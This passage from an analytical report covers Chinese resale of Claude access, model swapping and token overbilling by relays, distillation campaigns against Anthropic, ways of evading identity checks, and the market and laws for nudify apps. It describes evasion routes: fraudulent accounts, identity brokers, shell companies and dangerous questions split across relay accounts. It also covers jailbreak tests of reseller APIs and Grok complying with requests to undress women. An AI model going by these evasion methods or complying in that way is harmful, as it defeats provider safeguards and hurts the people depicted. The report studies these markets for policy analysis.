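Transfer stations commonly charge one yuan for tokens that would cost a dollar from Anthropic. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86%. Qian gives a range of 70–90% below the official price. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, by a Chinese user, reports dozens of services on Taobao charging between a tenth and a fifth of that price.

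The real discount depends on whether the seller counts tokens honestly. If a seller bills for three times as many tokens as the customer used, an 86% discount becomes 57%.

Chinese developers explain the prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning that a seller can profit from the same customer in three ways. The seller can obtain accounts cheaply or fraudulently, cheat the customer by supplying a weaker model than the one ordered or overstating the tokens used, and sell records of the customer's prompts and the model's answers.

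Several investigators have documented how sellers get cheap access by collecting free credits meant for new users, misusing discounts for schools and companies, and dividing one subscription among several customers. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that also found sellers using stolen credit cards and companies' unprotected customer-service chatbots. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 free programs that let other software use the free versions of AI products. Of these programs, 93% were created in 2026. Of the 62 AI services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 forbid at least one of the practices involved.

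This evidence doesn't show how much of the supply comes from crime. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost transfer stations almost nothing, like the stolen keys that Storm-2139 used, but Qian could not establish how many such accounts there are.

Subscriptions may matter more. Anthropic's $200 Max plan charges a flat monthly fee, while businesses that connect their own software to Claude pay by the token. A reseller charging one yuan per dollar's worth of tokens at official prices recovers the $200 once customers have used $1,400 worth. That seems achievable. *Half the 'AI APIs' You're Buying Are Lying to You*, by the anonymous blogger gogoduck912 (2026), puts the full value of such a plan at thousands of dollars. If customers used $4,000 worth, the reseller's cost would be five cents per dollar's worth of tokens.

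This arithmetic suggests that, if Anthropic leaves the account open long enough, sellers may be able to charge as little as 5% or 10% of official prices without the income from customers' records that Qian thinks they need. A very low price is therefore weak evidence that a seller is doing anything worse than sharing a subscription.

### Whether customers get the model they paid for

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, set out to test whether sellers supply the models they advertise. They began with academic papers, because researchers often publish the code for their experiments, which shows which service it calls. Among papers accepted by two large AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that used commercial language models, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that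 called the same addresses, which led them to more services, and repeated the search until they found no new ones.

Zhang and colleagues identified 17 services, which 187 papers had used. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Most of the researchers who used the services worked in places where providers restrict access, such as China. Zhang and colleagues are concerned that a paper may report results for GPT-5 when another model produced them, but they do not treat using the services as misconduct in itself.

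The researchers tested only three of the 17 services in depth, choosing popular ones that offered all the models they wanted to compare. They tested eight models on each service, for a total of 24 service-model combinations, or endpoints. They identified the model behind each endpoint by fingerprinting, in which a program sends a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but differed from it substantially.

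The 11 failures are quite different from each other:

| Model advertised | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-Chat | A small open-weight model from another developer | 4 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without extended reasoning | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini | A larger OpenAI model | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
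| DeepSeek-Chat | Another version of the same model | 1 |

The first two rows look like cheating, since the seller would save money by supplying the weaker model. But a seller would have no reason to replace GPT-5-mini with the more expensive GPT-5. Those matches may be fingerprinting errors, or the service may send requests wherever it has capacity.

Even some matches in the first row are doubtful. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. Yet these endpoints scored only two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, scored 3% on the same test. A model of that size is very unlikely to score so close to GPT-5, so something other than GLM-4-9B probably answered at least some of the questions.

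In the audit's best-known result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions on a medical knowledge test correctly through the official service, but an average of about 37% through the three shadow APIs. Qian and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* both give this as an example of model swapping, but the fingerprints of all three endpoints matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services supplied the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. The three scores were within one percentage point of each other, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or the same setting.

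Fingerprinting can't prove which model a service runs, because it only finds the closest match among the models it has on file, and a seller's instructions or settings can change the answers. The researchers' program was right 96% of the time on endpoints they had set up themselves, but this test covered only three pairs of models. An endpoint that passes may still switch models the next day, or from one request to the next.

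Ordinary hosting companies have similar problems. *One Token Is Enough (2026)* cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (35%) for Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original. The audit's rate of 45.83% is therefore less remarkable than it looks, and it does not mean that nearly half of all resellers cheat.

In a newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested better models and repeated their measurements. They bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays, leaving out services that lacked an English interface or took only cryptocurrency, so their sample is not typical of Chinese transfer stations. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no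 difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and quality, but they had only 24 endpoints from three services. Buyers still cannot rely on price, because some expensive relays failed and some cheap ones passed.

Wu and colleagues also found that, for identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. At one of them, the researchers could confirm that the customer paid for the extra tokens. The relays might have added hidden instructions to each request, which would use real tokens, or they might have reported false numbers. Customers can't tell which, because they don't see what the relays send.

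### Whether sellers trade in customers' conversations

A transfer station's operator can read everything that passes through it, as the operator of Poison Claude could. Programmers' requests are especially valuable. They can contain a company's private code, and they show how a model solved a real problem and whether the solution worked. A developer could use such records to train another model.

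Several Chinese developers have said that the discount is only a way to attract customers and that the records are the real business. Qian writes that nobody has verified whether operators systematically collect and sell the records, or to whom, though Tom's Hardware's summary of Qian's article presents the developers' claim as fact. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear source circulate on Hugging Face, but they could have come from transfer stations or from people who used their own accounts.

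Wu and colleagues acknowledge that outside tests can't show whether relays sell records of their customers' conversations, because a relay can store a conversation and still return a perfect answer. Better evidence would have to come from inside the trade, such as a seller's database, a buyer's records or a private project found in someone else's training data. Until then, the sale of records remains plausible but unproven. Customers with confidential work still have good reason to worry, since they depend entirely on the discretion of someone they usually can't identify.

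### Anthropic's accusations against Chinese AI companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using such resellers to copy Claude's abilities. The method, called distillation, trains one model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies obtained over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

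MiniMax had over 13 million of the exchanges, nearly four-fifths of the total. Moonshot had over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, had only about 150,000, or 1%.

Anthropic says it noticed the campaigns because their requests did not look like ordinary use. Hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of requests that could seem harmless individually, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic linked the campaigns to companies through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other firms. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior employees. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved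 nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Outsiders can't check these detailed claims, because Anthropic describes its evidence without publishing the records. The company also competes with the three firms and uses the same announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic presents the mixing as a way to avoid detection. Qian thinks this misunderstands the trade, because transfer stations mainly serve ordinary customers and an AI company may be just another buyer. A busy reseller would mix requests this way even if it had nothing to hide. If Qian is right, many of those accounts also carried requests from students and programmers, so the number of accounts is a poor measure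 of how much the three companies copied.

Average use per account was also modest. The Insider's *FT: Anthropic закрыла лазейки, через которые китайские компании использовали чат-бот Claude* reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of making nearly 29 million requests through 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 26 requests per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily make. Use was probably uneven across accounts, but with an average this low, a limit on each account would not have been enough to stop the requests.

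### New controls in 2026

Anthropic had tightened its rules before these accusations. In September 2025 it barred any company more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries, wherever the company operates. In April 2026 it began asking some users to verify their identity with a government document and a live photograph, either for certain uses or when an account looks suspicious.

According to Qian, the White House issued a memo on April 23 accusing Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The six were Alibaba, StepFun, Z.ai and the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that some of the distillation went through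 transfer stations.

The agencies want AI companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use, and to share what they find with cloud companies and aggregators. They also recommend subtly altering the answers suspected distillers receive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that a provider could route these users to a weaker model without telling them.

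This last recommendation could affect many people who are not distilling. If an AI company distills through a pool of accounts that ordinary customers also use, a programmer in that pool may receive worse code. The programmer would probably conclude that the transfer station had swapped the model, and an audit like that of Zhang and colleagues could reach the same wrong conclusion. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that do not harm legitimate customers, but people who use a transfer station are not legitimate customers under its terms.

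Some large companies had bypassed the ban without using transfer stations. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarises a Financial Times investigation, which found that Ant gave employees corporate accounts through its Singapore business and that ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. These practices broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly no American or Chinese law. Anthropic responded by checking signals such as the time zone of a user's computer, and by pursuing transfer stations. Team Cymru has since given AI providers the addresses of the relays it found.

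### What the identity checks have changed

Qian argues that every new control has produced a new trade in ways around it. When Anthropic asked for foreign phone numbers and bank cards, suppliers sold them, and brokers have sold identities too since it began checking them. Cheng's reporting from late 2026 supports this. Brokers working for Chinese buyers recruited Indonesians to open accounts and complete the checks. One woman earned about $1, which she estimated at 3% of her monthly income. A student who recruited others said each job paid about $3, which she split with the recruit. Neither knew who would use the accounts.

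Many of these brokers could reuse existing operations. Some had previously arranged identity checks for customers of cryptocurrency exchanges and could use the same workers. Other sellers have moved towards business accounts. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that resellers now set up shell companies in several countries to sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. Switching methods in response to enforcement is a form of displacement.

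But a control can reduce an existing trade even if it creates a new one. On November 8, an Indonesian publication counted 28 offers of help with Claude's identity checks from 16 sellers, and a price-tracking site showed them starting at 65 yuan, or about $10. If every new account needed a check, a $10 fee would make it pointless to open one just to collect $5 of free credit. The fee would matter much less to a reseller who plans to sell over $1,400 worth of tokens from a $200 subscription.

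Closing accounts quickly probably hurts resellers more. A reseller whose subscription lasts a week must recover the whole fee in that week, then pay for another account and perhaps another check. One seller warned customers that Anthropic might ban an account right after it passed the check, and offered no refund. Liu estimates he has lost nearly 20 accounts. He told Cheng he might spend the money on Google's Gemini if he loses another, although he was also impressed that Gemini had solved a problem Claude could not. Another buyer, the AI researcher Macheng Shen, paid about $190 for an account and was never able to log in.

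One shop's prices also suggest that people who want their own account are mainly paying for a way around the ban, since they no longer get much of a discount. At the end of November, the shop charged $180 a month for a Max account and another $20 for the identity check, which together come to about the $200 that Qian gives as the official price of a Max plan.

The strongest claim that controls work comes from the blogger gogoduck912, who writes that a technical change by Anthropic in January 2026 cut two large resellers' revenue by 60–80% and effectively ended the resale of subscriptions. The blogger gives no source for the revenue figures and misreports the CISPA audit as a test of all 17 services. The claim that subscription resale ended was at least premature, since in September Team Cymru found thousands of relays running software that can turn subscriptions into access for resale. A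 large but temporary fall in revenue would still fit Qian's account of sellers who adapt.

Identity checks may also push people towards transfer stations. One broker told Cheng that he charges individuals more than he charges people who buy accounts in bulk, and a transfer station can split the cost of a check among the customers who share an account. Someone who once had a private account may therefore find a shared one cheaper. Anthropic would then have more trouble recognising that person's activity, because it would be mixed with other customers' requests.

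People who lend their identities for the checks also take a risk, and are paid only about a dollar. Qian warns that criminals could reuse a face or document collected for a Claude account to open a bank account or take out a loan. The person named on the document would then have to explain the account or loan.

Nobody has published a count of Claude's users in China before and after the checks began. The available evidence suggests that the checks have made access more expensive and less reliable but have not ended it, and that they have hurt individual buyers more than the operators of large pools.

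### Country restrictions and safety restrictions

A transfer station, or proxy reseller, completely defeats Anthropic's ban on use in China by hiding who the customer is. Like stolen access, it leaves most of the safeguards against harmful requests in place. For example, the refusal to help with a biological weapon is based on the request and applies wherever the customer is.

Zhang and colleagues found that the three shadow APIs were not consistently more permissive than the official services. They sent harmful requests to both, using known jailbreaks, and graded how harmful the answers were. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another, GPT-5-mini scored higher through one reseller than through OpenAI, but only by 0.04 to 0.02. A seller who substitutes an open-weight model might unintentionally supply weaker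 or stronger safeguards.

Anthropic connects the two restrictions by arguing that models trained on Claude's answers are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. If a Chinese company publishes such a model, people anywhere can use the copied abilities without those safeguards. This is a reasonable concern, and Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2, is among the companies that the US agencies accuse. But a developer decides whether to train a model to refuse, whatever other data it uses. Distillation may explain some of GLM-5.2's abilities, but it doesn't explain why Z.ai left the model with so few refusals.

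The more direct danger is that a transfer station can hide terrorists as well as it hides programmers. Qian warns that someone planning an attack could divide a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, which might reach Anthropic through different accounts. If Anthropic closed one of these accounts, the station's operator would replace it and might never find out which customer had caused the closure.

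Qian does not cite a case in which this has happened. Anthropic's investigation also connected thousands of accounts and identified individual researchers, so a proxy does not hide everything. But those campaigns involved many thousands of similar requests. A person who asks 20 dangerous questions leaves much less of a pattern, and those questions are mixed in with other customers' ordinary work.

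The operator of the transfer station is better placed to notice misuse, because all of a customer's requests pass through one server along with the payment details. The program most relays use includes a feature for reviewing prompts. An operator who found something alarming could drop the customer, but would have a strong reason not to tell Anthropic, which would probably close the relay's accounts.

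## Apps that make fake nude images, and the campaign against their suppliers

Proxy resellers mostly leave a model's refusals in place, but sellers of "nudify" tools offer realistic nude pictures of real people, made from ordinary photographs without their consent, which mainstream image services are supposed to refuse to make. Websites, phone apps and Telegram bots sell these pictures for as little as $1 each. Authorities have gone further against these suppliers than against other intermediaries, partly because the person harmed is not the customer and never agreed to it.

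Until a few years ago, making such images took skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, describes how face-swapping programs gave way to image generators that almost anyone can use. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), sellers typically build on general-purpose open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, which they can run without a provider's filters. Hobbyists fine-tune these models and share the results. *Monet* (2026) counted 23,947 image models tailored for harmful services on eight hosting sites, and found that they persisted despite removals. A nudify site runs such a model for its customers, much as Abliteration.ai does for text.

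Around the new year of 2026, xAI's Grok, a mainstream service, often complied when users of the social network X publicly asked it to undress women in photographs. Access was limited to paying users on January 9, and new safeguards followed on January 14. The institute found more than 428,000 posts between November and April 1 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most were from the weeks before January 11, and by March there were about 15,000 a month. The count covers requests found by keyword, not finished images. The safeguards probably discouraged many people from asking, though press attention had also faded by March, and some people may have gone to the specialist sites instead.

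### Sites, visitors and revenue

The institute's researchers found 181 websites in March 2026 by searching Google, Bing and Yahoo, following links and collecting addresses from social media. They checked each site by hand but did not make any images. The sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026. This figure comes from SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic with a statistical model and had no data for 21 of the sites.

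The number of people who wanted fake nudes is probably much lower. Someone who visits three sites may be counted three times, and the list includes face-swapping tools and photo editors that have other uses but lack adequate safeguards. The total also seems to depend heavily on which sites are counted. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading nudify sites in October 2025. The ten busiest sites on the institute's list had 161 million visits in the three months from December, or nearly 54 million a month. Traffic is unlikely to have grown fivefold so quickly, so the two lists probably cover different parts of the market.

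Older counts don't show a clear trend either. The institute cites a 2023 investigation in which Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found that 34 providers' websites had 24 million unique visitors in one month. In July 2025, Indicator reported that 85 sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month.

Estimates of revenue are even weaker. Indicator estimated that 18 of the 85 sites made $2.6 million to $18.4 million over six months, according to Henry in *This country is banning ‘nudify’ apps. How will it actually work?*. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind the trade, cites Indicator for a total of over $36 million. The 18 sites would earn that much in a year at the top of the range, so it looks like a maximum for those sites rather than a minimum for the whole market. At the bottom of the range, they would earn about $5 million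 a year. Revenue from the other 67 sites would add to either figure.

One large service claims to have paid $2.6 million to affiliates, people who earn a commission for bringing in customers. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* could not verify the claim. The institute reports that such a programme pays up to 40% of revenue, so if the claim is true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. But the service uses the figure to recruit more affiliates, which gives it a reason to exaggerate.

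Phone apps may bring in more money than websites. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. The group said that people had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times and that the apps had earned $117 million. These totals presumably include many customers who only wanted ordinary photo editing, so they can't be added to the estimates for dedicated sites.

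### The companies that keep the sites running

Indicator also examined the source code of its 85 sites and reported that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivered content for 62 of them, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. The institute's automated survey of 181 sites in 2026 looked at domain registrations, security certificates and other public technical data. Cloudflare served 104 of the sites and another hosting company, Vercel, served 28. The registrar Namecheap had registered 65 of the domains. A Google tool for managing tracking code appeared on 93 sites.

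The institute says there is no suggestion that these infrastructure companies know what their services support. Not knowing is plausible for a company that runs an automated service with millions of customers. It became less convincing as a general excuse after Indicator published its findings in July 2025, because companies could then have checked their own customers for similar sites.

Payments are harder to trace. Many sites name ordinary payment companies (Square on 39, Stripe on at least 25 and PayPal on 20), but a name or logo does not prove that the company handles the money. When the researchers examined 28 sites more closely, they found "pay by card" options that passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Another site recruited people to collect customers' payments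 through their personal accounts. Sellers would have little need for these workarounds if payment companies accepted them freely, so the companies' rules seem to have some effect. But sellers still get paid this way, and Apple and Google may help to process payments for Telegram bots that their own rules would exclude as apps.

Advertising on large platforms is easier to see. The institute found over 600 identical advertisements for a nudify tool that ran on Facebook and Instagram in the UK between April and July 2025. The number of customers such advertising brings is less clear. Display advertising and social media together supplied about 6% of visits to the ten busiest sites, while more than half of the visitors came directly. Some direct visitors may have first learned of the site from an advertisement, so the 6% figure probably understates the influence of advertising.

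### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's City Attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites. The Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) reports that he accused them of violating state and federal laws on deepfake, revenge and child pornography, as well as California's law against unfair competition. Chiu's claims, unlike Microsoft's main claims against Storm-2139, concern the images and the business of making them, so they could also work against a seller that runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

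The complaint used the sites' marketing as evidence against them. It alleged that their "primary purpose" was to create fake nudes of women and girls without consent, and that they had received over 200 million visits in six months, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *San Francisco sues popular AI sites to “undress,” “nudify” women & girls* (2024). Chiu's office did not yet know who owned many of the sites. Fortune (2024) located operators in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

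The first settlement came in June 2025. MLex's *Websites that make deepfake porn shut down, San Francisco city attorney announces* (2025) reports that Briver LLC, which had allegedly run two sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating such sites. By then, San Francisco City Attorney Chiu said, ten of the world's most-visited sites of this type were offline or no longer accessible in California. By the time of a later interview with Indicator, 11 of the 22 sites whose operators Chiu had sued were shut down in California, and there had been two settlements.

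This is a real result for one city's lawyers, but sites that are "no longer accessible in California" may still be running. An operator can block visitors from one state and keep serving everyone else, and Californians can often get around such a block. The $100,000 penalty was also modest, and probably mattered less to the company than the permanent ban. By Indicator's estimates, an average site among the 18 would earn that much in between two and a half weeks and four months, although Briver's sites may have earned less.

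The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) quotes legal experts who expect the litigation to raise free speech questions under the First Amendment. A settlement does not resolve these questions. An operator who fought the case could argue that the software has lawful uses, such as editing one's own picture, but would have to explain why the site advertised a different use.

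### Meta's lawsuit and the app stores

In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sued Joy Timeline HK Limited in Hong Kong. The company is behind a network of apps called CrushAI, which had placed thousands of advertisements on Meta's services over the previous year. Indicator reports that Meta accused the company of repeatedly getting around its advertising review and wanted to stop it from advertising on Meta's services again. Meta also promised to share information about such advertisements and accounts with other technology companies, according to Claims Journal (2025).

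Reviewing advertisers is difficult because sellers can disguise their apps. Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) connected further companies to CrushAI and described an app listed in Apple's and Google's stores as an AI companion for emotional support. Advertisements linked to the app offered nude images of real women. A reviewer who saw only the store entry would have had little reason to reject it.

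Meta's lawsuit was also narrow, because complete victory would keep one company's advertisements off Meta's services but would not close that company's apps or stop other advertisers. Between September 10 and its count late in 2025, Indicator found at least 9,156 more advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram, bringing its total for the year to more than 25,000. Meta has mixed incentives because it earns money from such advertisements until it removes them.

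The app stores have had more visible success. Apple and Google deleted most of the apps that the Tech Transparency Project identified in January 2026. In March the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched both stores using common terms and still found numerous nudify apps, but the same searches in June found none. The change came after months of publicity and at about the time a new British offence took effect, so it is hard to say what caused it. A clean search also does not prove that the apps are gone, because photo editors and face-swapping apps that can do the same thing under a harmless description are much harder to find by keyword.

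### What came back

Visits to Indicator's ten leading sites rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, despite the first San Francisco settlement and Meta's lawsuit. Sellers on Telegram have recovered even faster. The institute describes bots that reappear soon after Telegram removes them, and says some tell customers in advance where to find a replacement.

Websites can recover quickly because many share an operator. Among the 28 sites the institute studied closely, shared icons alone revealed at least 12 groups of domains under common control, and other clues linked more. An operator with several sites can lose one and send its customers to another, so 11 closed or blocked sites may represent fewer than 11 defeated operators.

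A supplier can sometimes do more lasting damage by withdrawing its service. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* describes how a large deepfake pornography website, with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025. Its operators announced that an essential service provider had withdrawn permanently and that they had lost too much data to continue. Nobody has identified the provider or its reasons. The site mainly distributed images, and a site's accumulated content and users are harder to replace than a domain name. A seller of nudify tools has less to lose in this way because it can put a copy of its software on another company's computers.

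### Laws against the image and laws against the tool

Legislators can ban making or sharing the images, and they can also ban supplying the tools for making them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made by AI. It also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not criminalise creating an image or supplying the tool. A nudify site that gives the picture only to its customer may therefore fall outside both the publication offence and the removal rule, though other laws may apply.

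Indicator found ten nudify services on mainstream platforms in the two weeks after the Act passed. This is weak evidence of whether the law works, because the Act did not ban those services and the platforms still had a year to prepare their removal procedures.

The United Kingdom has gone much further. Since February 6, 2026, creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to do so, has been a crime there under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. The government then targeted suppliers with a new clause on nudification tools, which it added partly in response to an amendment by Baroness Bertin. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained the clause in a letter to a fellow member of the House of Lords.

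That clause became section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for creating fake intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. Managers who consent to their company's offence are also liable. The offence applies to British companies acting abroad, which could matter for one of the busiest sites in the institute's survey. Its operators had registered companies in England and Belize and chosen Estonian law for their terms of service. The law will be harder to use against a foreign operator with no British company.

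A separate section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* concerns tools for making sexual abuse images of children. It would ban possessing such a tool as well as making or supplying one, with a maximum sentence of five years. Parliament has passed this section, but it had not taken effect by late July 2026, and it is unclear whether it has since. British law already forbids making the images.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's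 App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudify apps.

| Law | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish the images; platforms that host users' posts | In force, including the platforms' duty to remove images since May 2026 |
| UK offences of creating or requesting an image | Users | In force since February 6, 2026 |
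| UK offence covering nudification tools | People and companies that make, adapt, supply or offer them | In force since June 29, 2026 |
| UK offence covering tools for child abuse images | People and companies that make, adapt, possess, supply or offer them | Passed, but not in force in late July; later status unclear |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Companies and others that put a system on the market; organisations and professionals that use one for this purpose | Applies since December 2, 2026 |

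The EU ban does not cover private customers, because the AI Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. National criminal law has to deal with those customers. Enforcement against sellers may also be uneven. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* relays concerns that many national authorities lack the legal powers they need. The Commission's guidelines are still drafts, open for comment until January 8, 2027.

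### How to define a forbidden tool

A law against a tool has to distinguish it from other software that could produce the same result, and the simplest test is the tool's purpose. Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'* reports that when Britain announced its ban, the head of the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child abuse images, said nudify apps have "no reason to exist as a product". If an app's only function is unlawful, banning it does almost no harm to legitimate users.

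Whether a tool is illegal can depend on who decides its purpose. If the seller's own description were decisive, the app that promised emotional support would be legal. The British offence instead depends on whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the seller supplied the tool for making such images, so a court can look at advertisements, examples and prices. An Australian bill proposed in 2025 set a stricter test, covering tools that make child abuse material only if that was their "dominant or sole purpose". A seller could therefore add enough harmless features to argue that making this material was no longer the tool's dominant purpose.

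The EU also considers a system's purpose, but adds a test based on design. A system with other intended uses is still illegal if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the forbidden images without significant technical changes, and its provider has not added reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards mentioned in the regulation include removing material from training data, teaching refusals, filtering and monitoring for abuse. The test could cover a photo editor that never advertises undressing but does it on request, or a service that behaves as Grok did in January. Providers also have to respond when people report misuse. British law has a partly similar effect, because it lets an accused supplier defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse.

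Both laws still allow some nude images. The EU ban exempts images of people who have given explicit consent, medical uses, and art that does not realistically depict an identifiable person. A service designed to make intimate images with consent can stay on the market if it can reliably collect and demonstrate that consent. Few existing sites would meet this requirement. Only two of the 163 that the institute could open from the UK even verified that their users were adults.

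An open-weight image model is a harder case. Its developer may have intended it for illustration and added safeguards that someone else later removed. Under the British test, the original developer would probably not count as supplying a nudify tool, but a person who fine-tuned the model for that purpose and published the result could. The EU regulation requires demands for corrective measures to take account of how a system was released, including open-source releases. That is sensible, but it does not specify how much a developer must do before publication.

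Some altered models fall in between. The institute cites research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models fine-tuned to reproduce the likenesses of real people. Someone could use such a model to make a harmless portrait, or combine it with another model to make a fake nude. The British offence includes tools that facilitate making the images, so how a publisher describes and promotes a model could determine whether the offence applies.

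Text models without refusals fit these definitions even less well. A forbidden image has recognisable features, since it shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent, but a phishing email may read exactly like a real message from a bank. A law against chatbots intended for crime could probably cover Kriminal or WormGPT because of their marketing. It would be much harder to apply to a general model that refuses nothing, because the publisher need not say who the model is for.

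## Why people buy from these services, and who can trust whom

A nudify site can charge $1 for a picture that its customer could make at home with a free model. Customers pay because making the picture themselves would take a suitable computer and some practice. People who buy criminal chatbots, resold Claude access or use of a hosted model that doesn't refuse requests make much the same choice.

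### Buying or doing it oneself

In general, a person has reason to buy when:

price + expected loss from fraud or exposure < cost of the skill, computing power and anonymity to do it alone

This assumes that both routes lead to equally good results. If the paid service is better, the buyer will accept a higher price.

Suppose someone would need three hours to get a model with its safeguards removed running on a computer they already own, and values their time at $20 an hour. Setting it up themselves has a one-time cost of $60. A service charges $13 a month, and they count the risk that its operator misuses what they type as another $5, for a total of $18 a month. The service is therefore cheaper only if they need it for three months or less. People with a brief need will tend to buy, while regular users have more reason to learn to set up a model themselves.

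The older criminal market for crypters shows a similar pattern. Crypters are programs that disguise malicious software so that antivirus products don't recognise it. Like a jailbreak, a crypter gets its user past somebody else's protection. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026) examined 491 discussion threads from January 2020 to August 2025 on Exploit, the forum where Luciferus later advertised. Its figures are advertised prices, not records of sales. Buyers with a single file to disguise had budgets of about $100 to $1,000. Some buyers offered $1,500 to $20,000 for the tool itself, to work independently or open their own service. Others tried to hire a developer for $5,000 to $15,000 a month, complaining that the services open to everyone were slow and unstable.

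Something similar may be starting with AI. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that since January 2026 more forum members have offered to hire AI specialists or partner with them.

These services save customers different kinds of effort or expense. Storm-2139's users did not have to program. Customers of transfer stations do not have to find a foreign phone number and bank card, and Abliteration.ai's customers do not have to buy expensive computers. Wanting anonymity can be a reason either to use a service or to avoid one. Nobody else sees what a person asks a model running on their own computer, but a person who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account risks discovery by the provider. A wrapper hides them from the provider but reveals their requests to the wrapper's operator, who is a stranger.

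Many people need neither a seller nor a model with its safeguards removed, because a mainstream chatbot will answer their question, sometimes after they lie about why they are asking. Sellers have to compete with mainstream chatbots too.

### What sellers can charge for once removal is free

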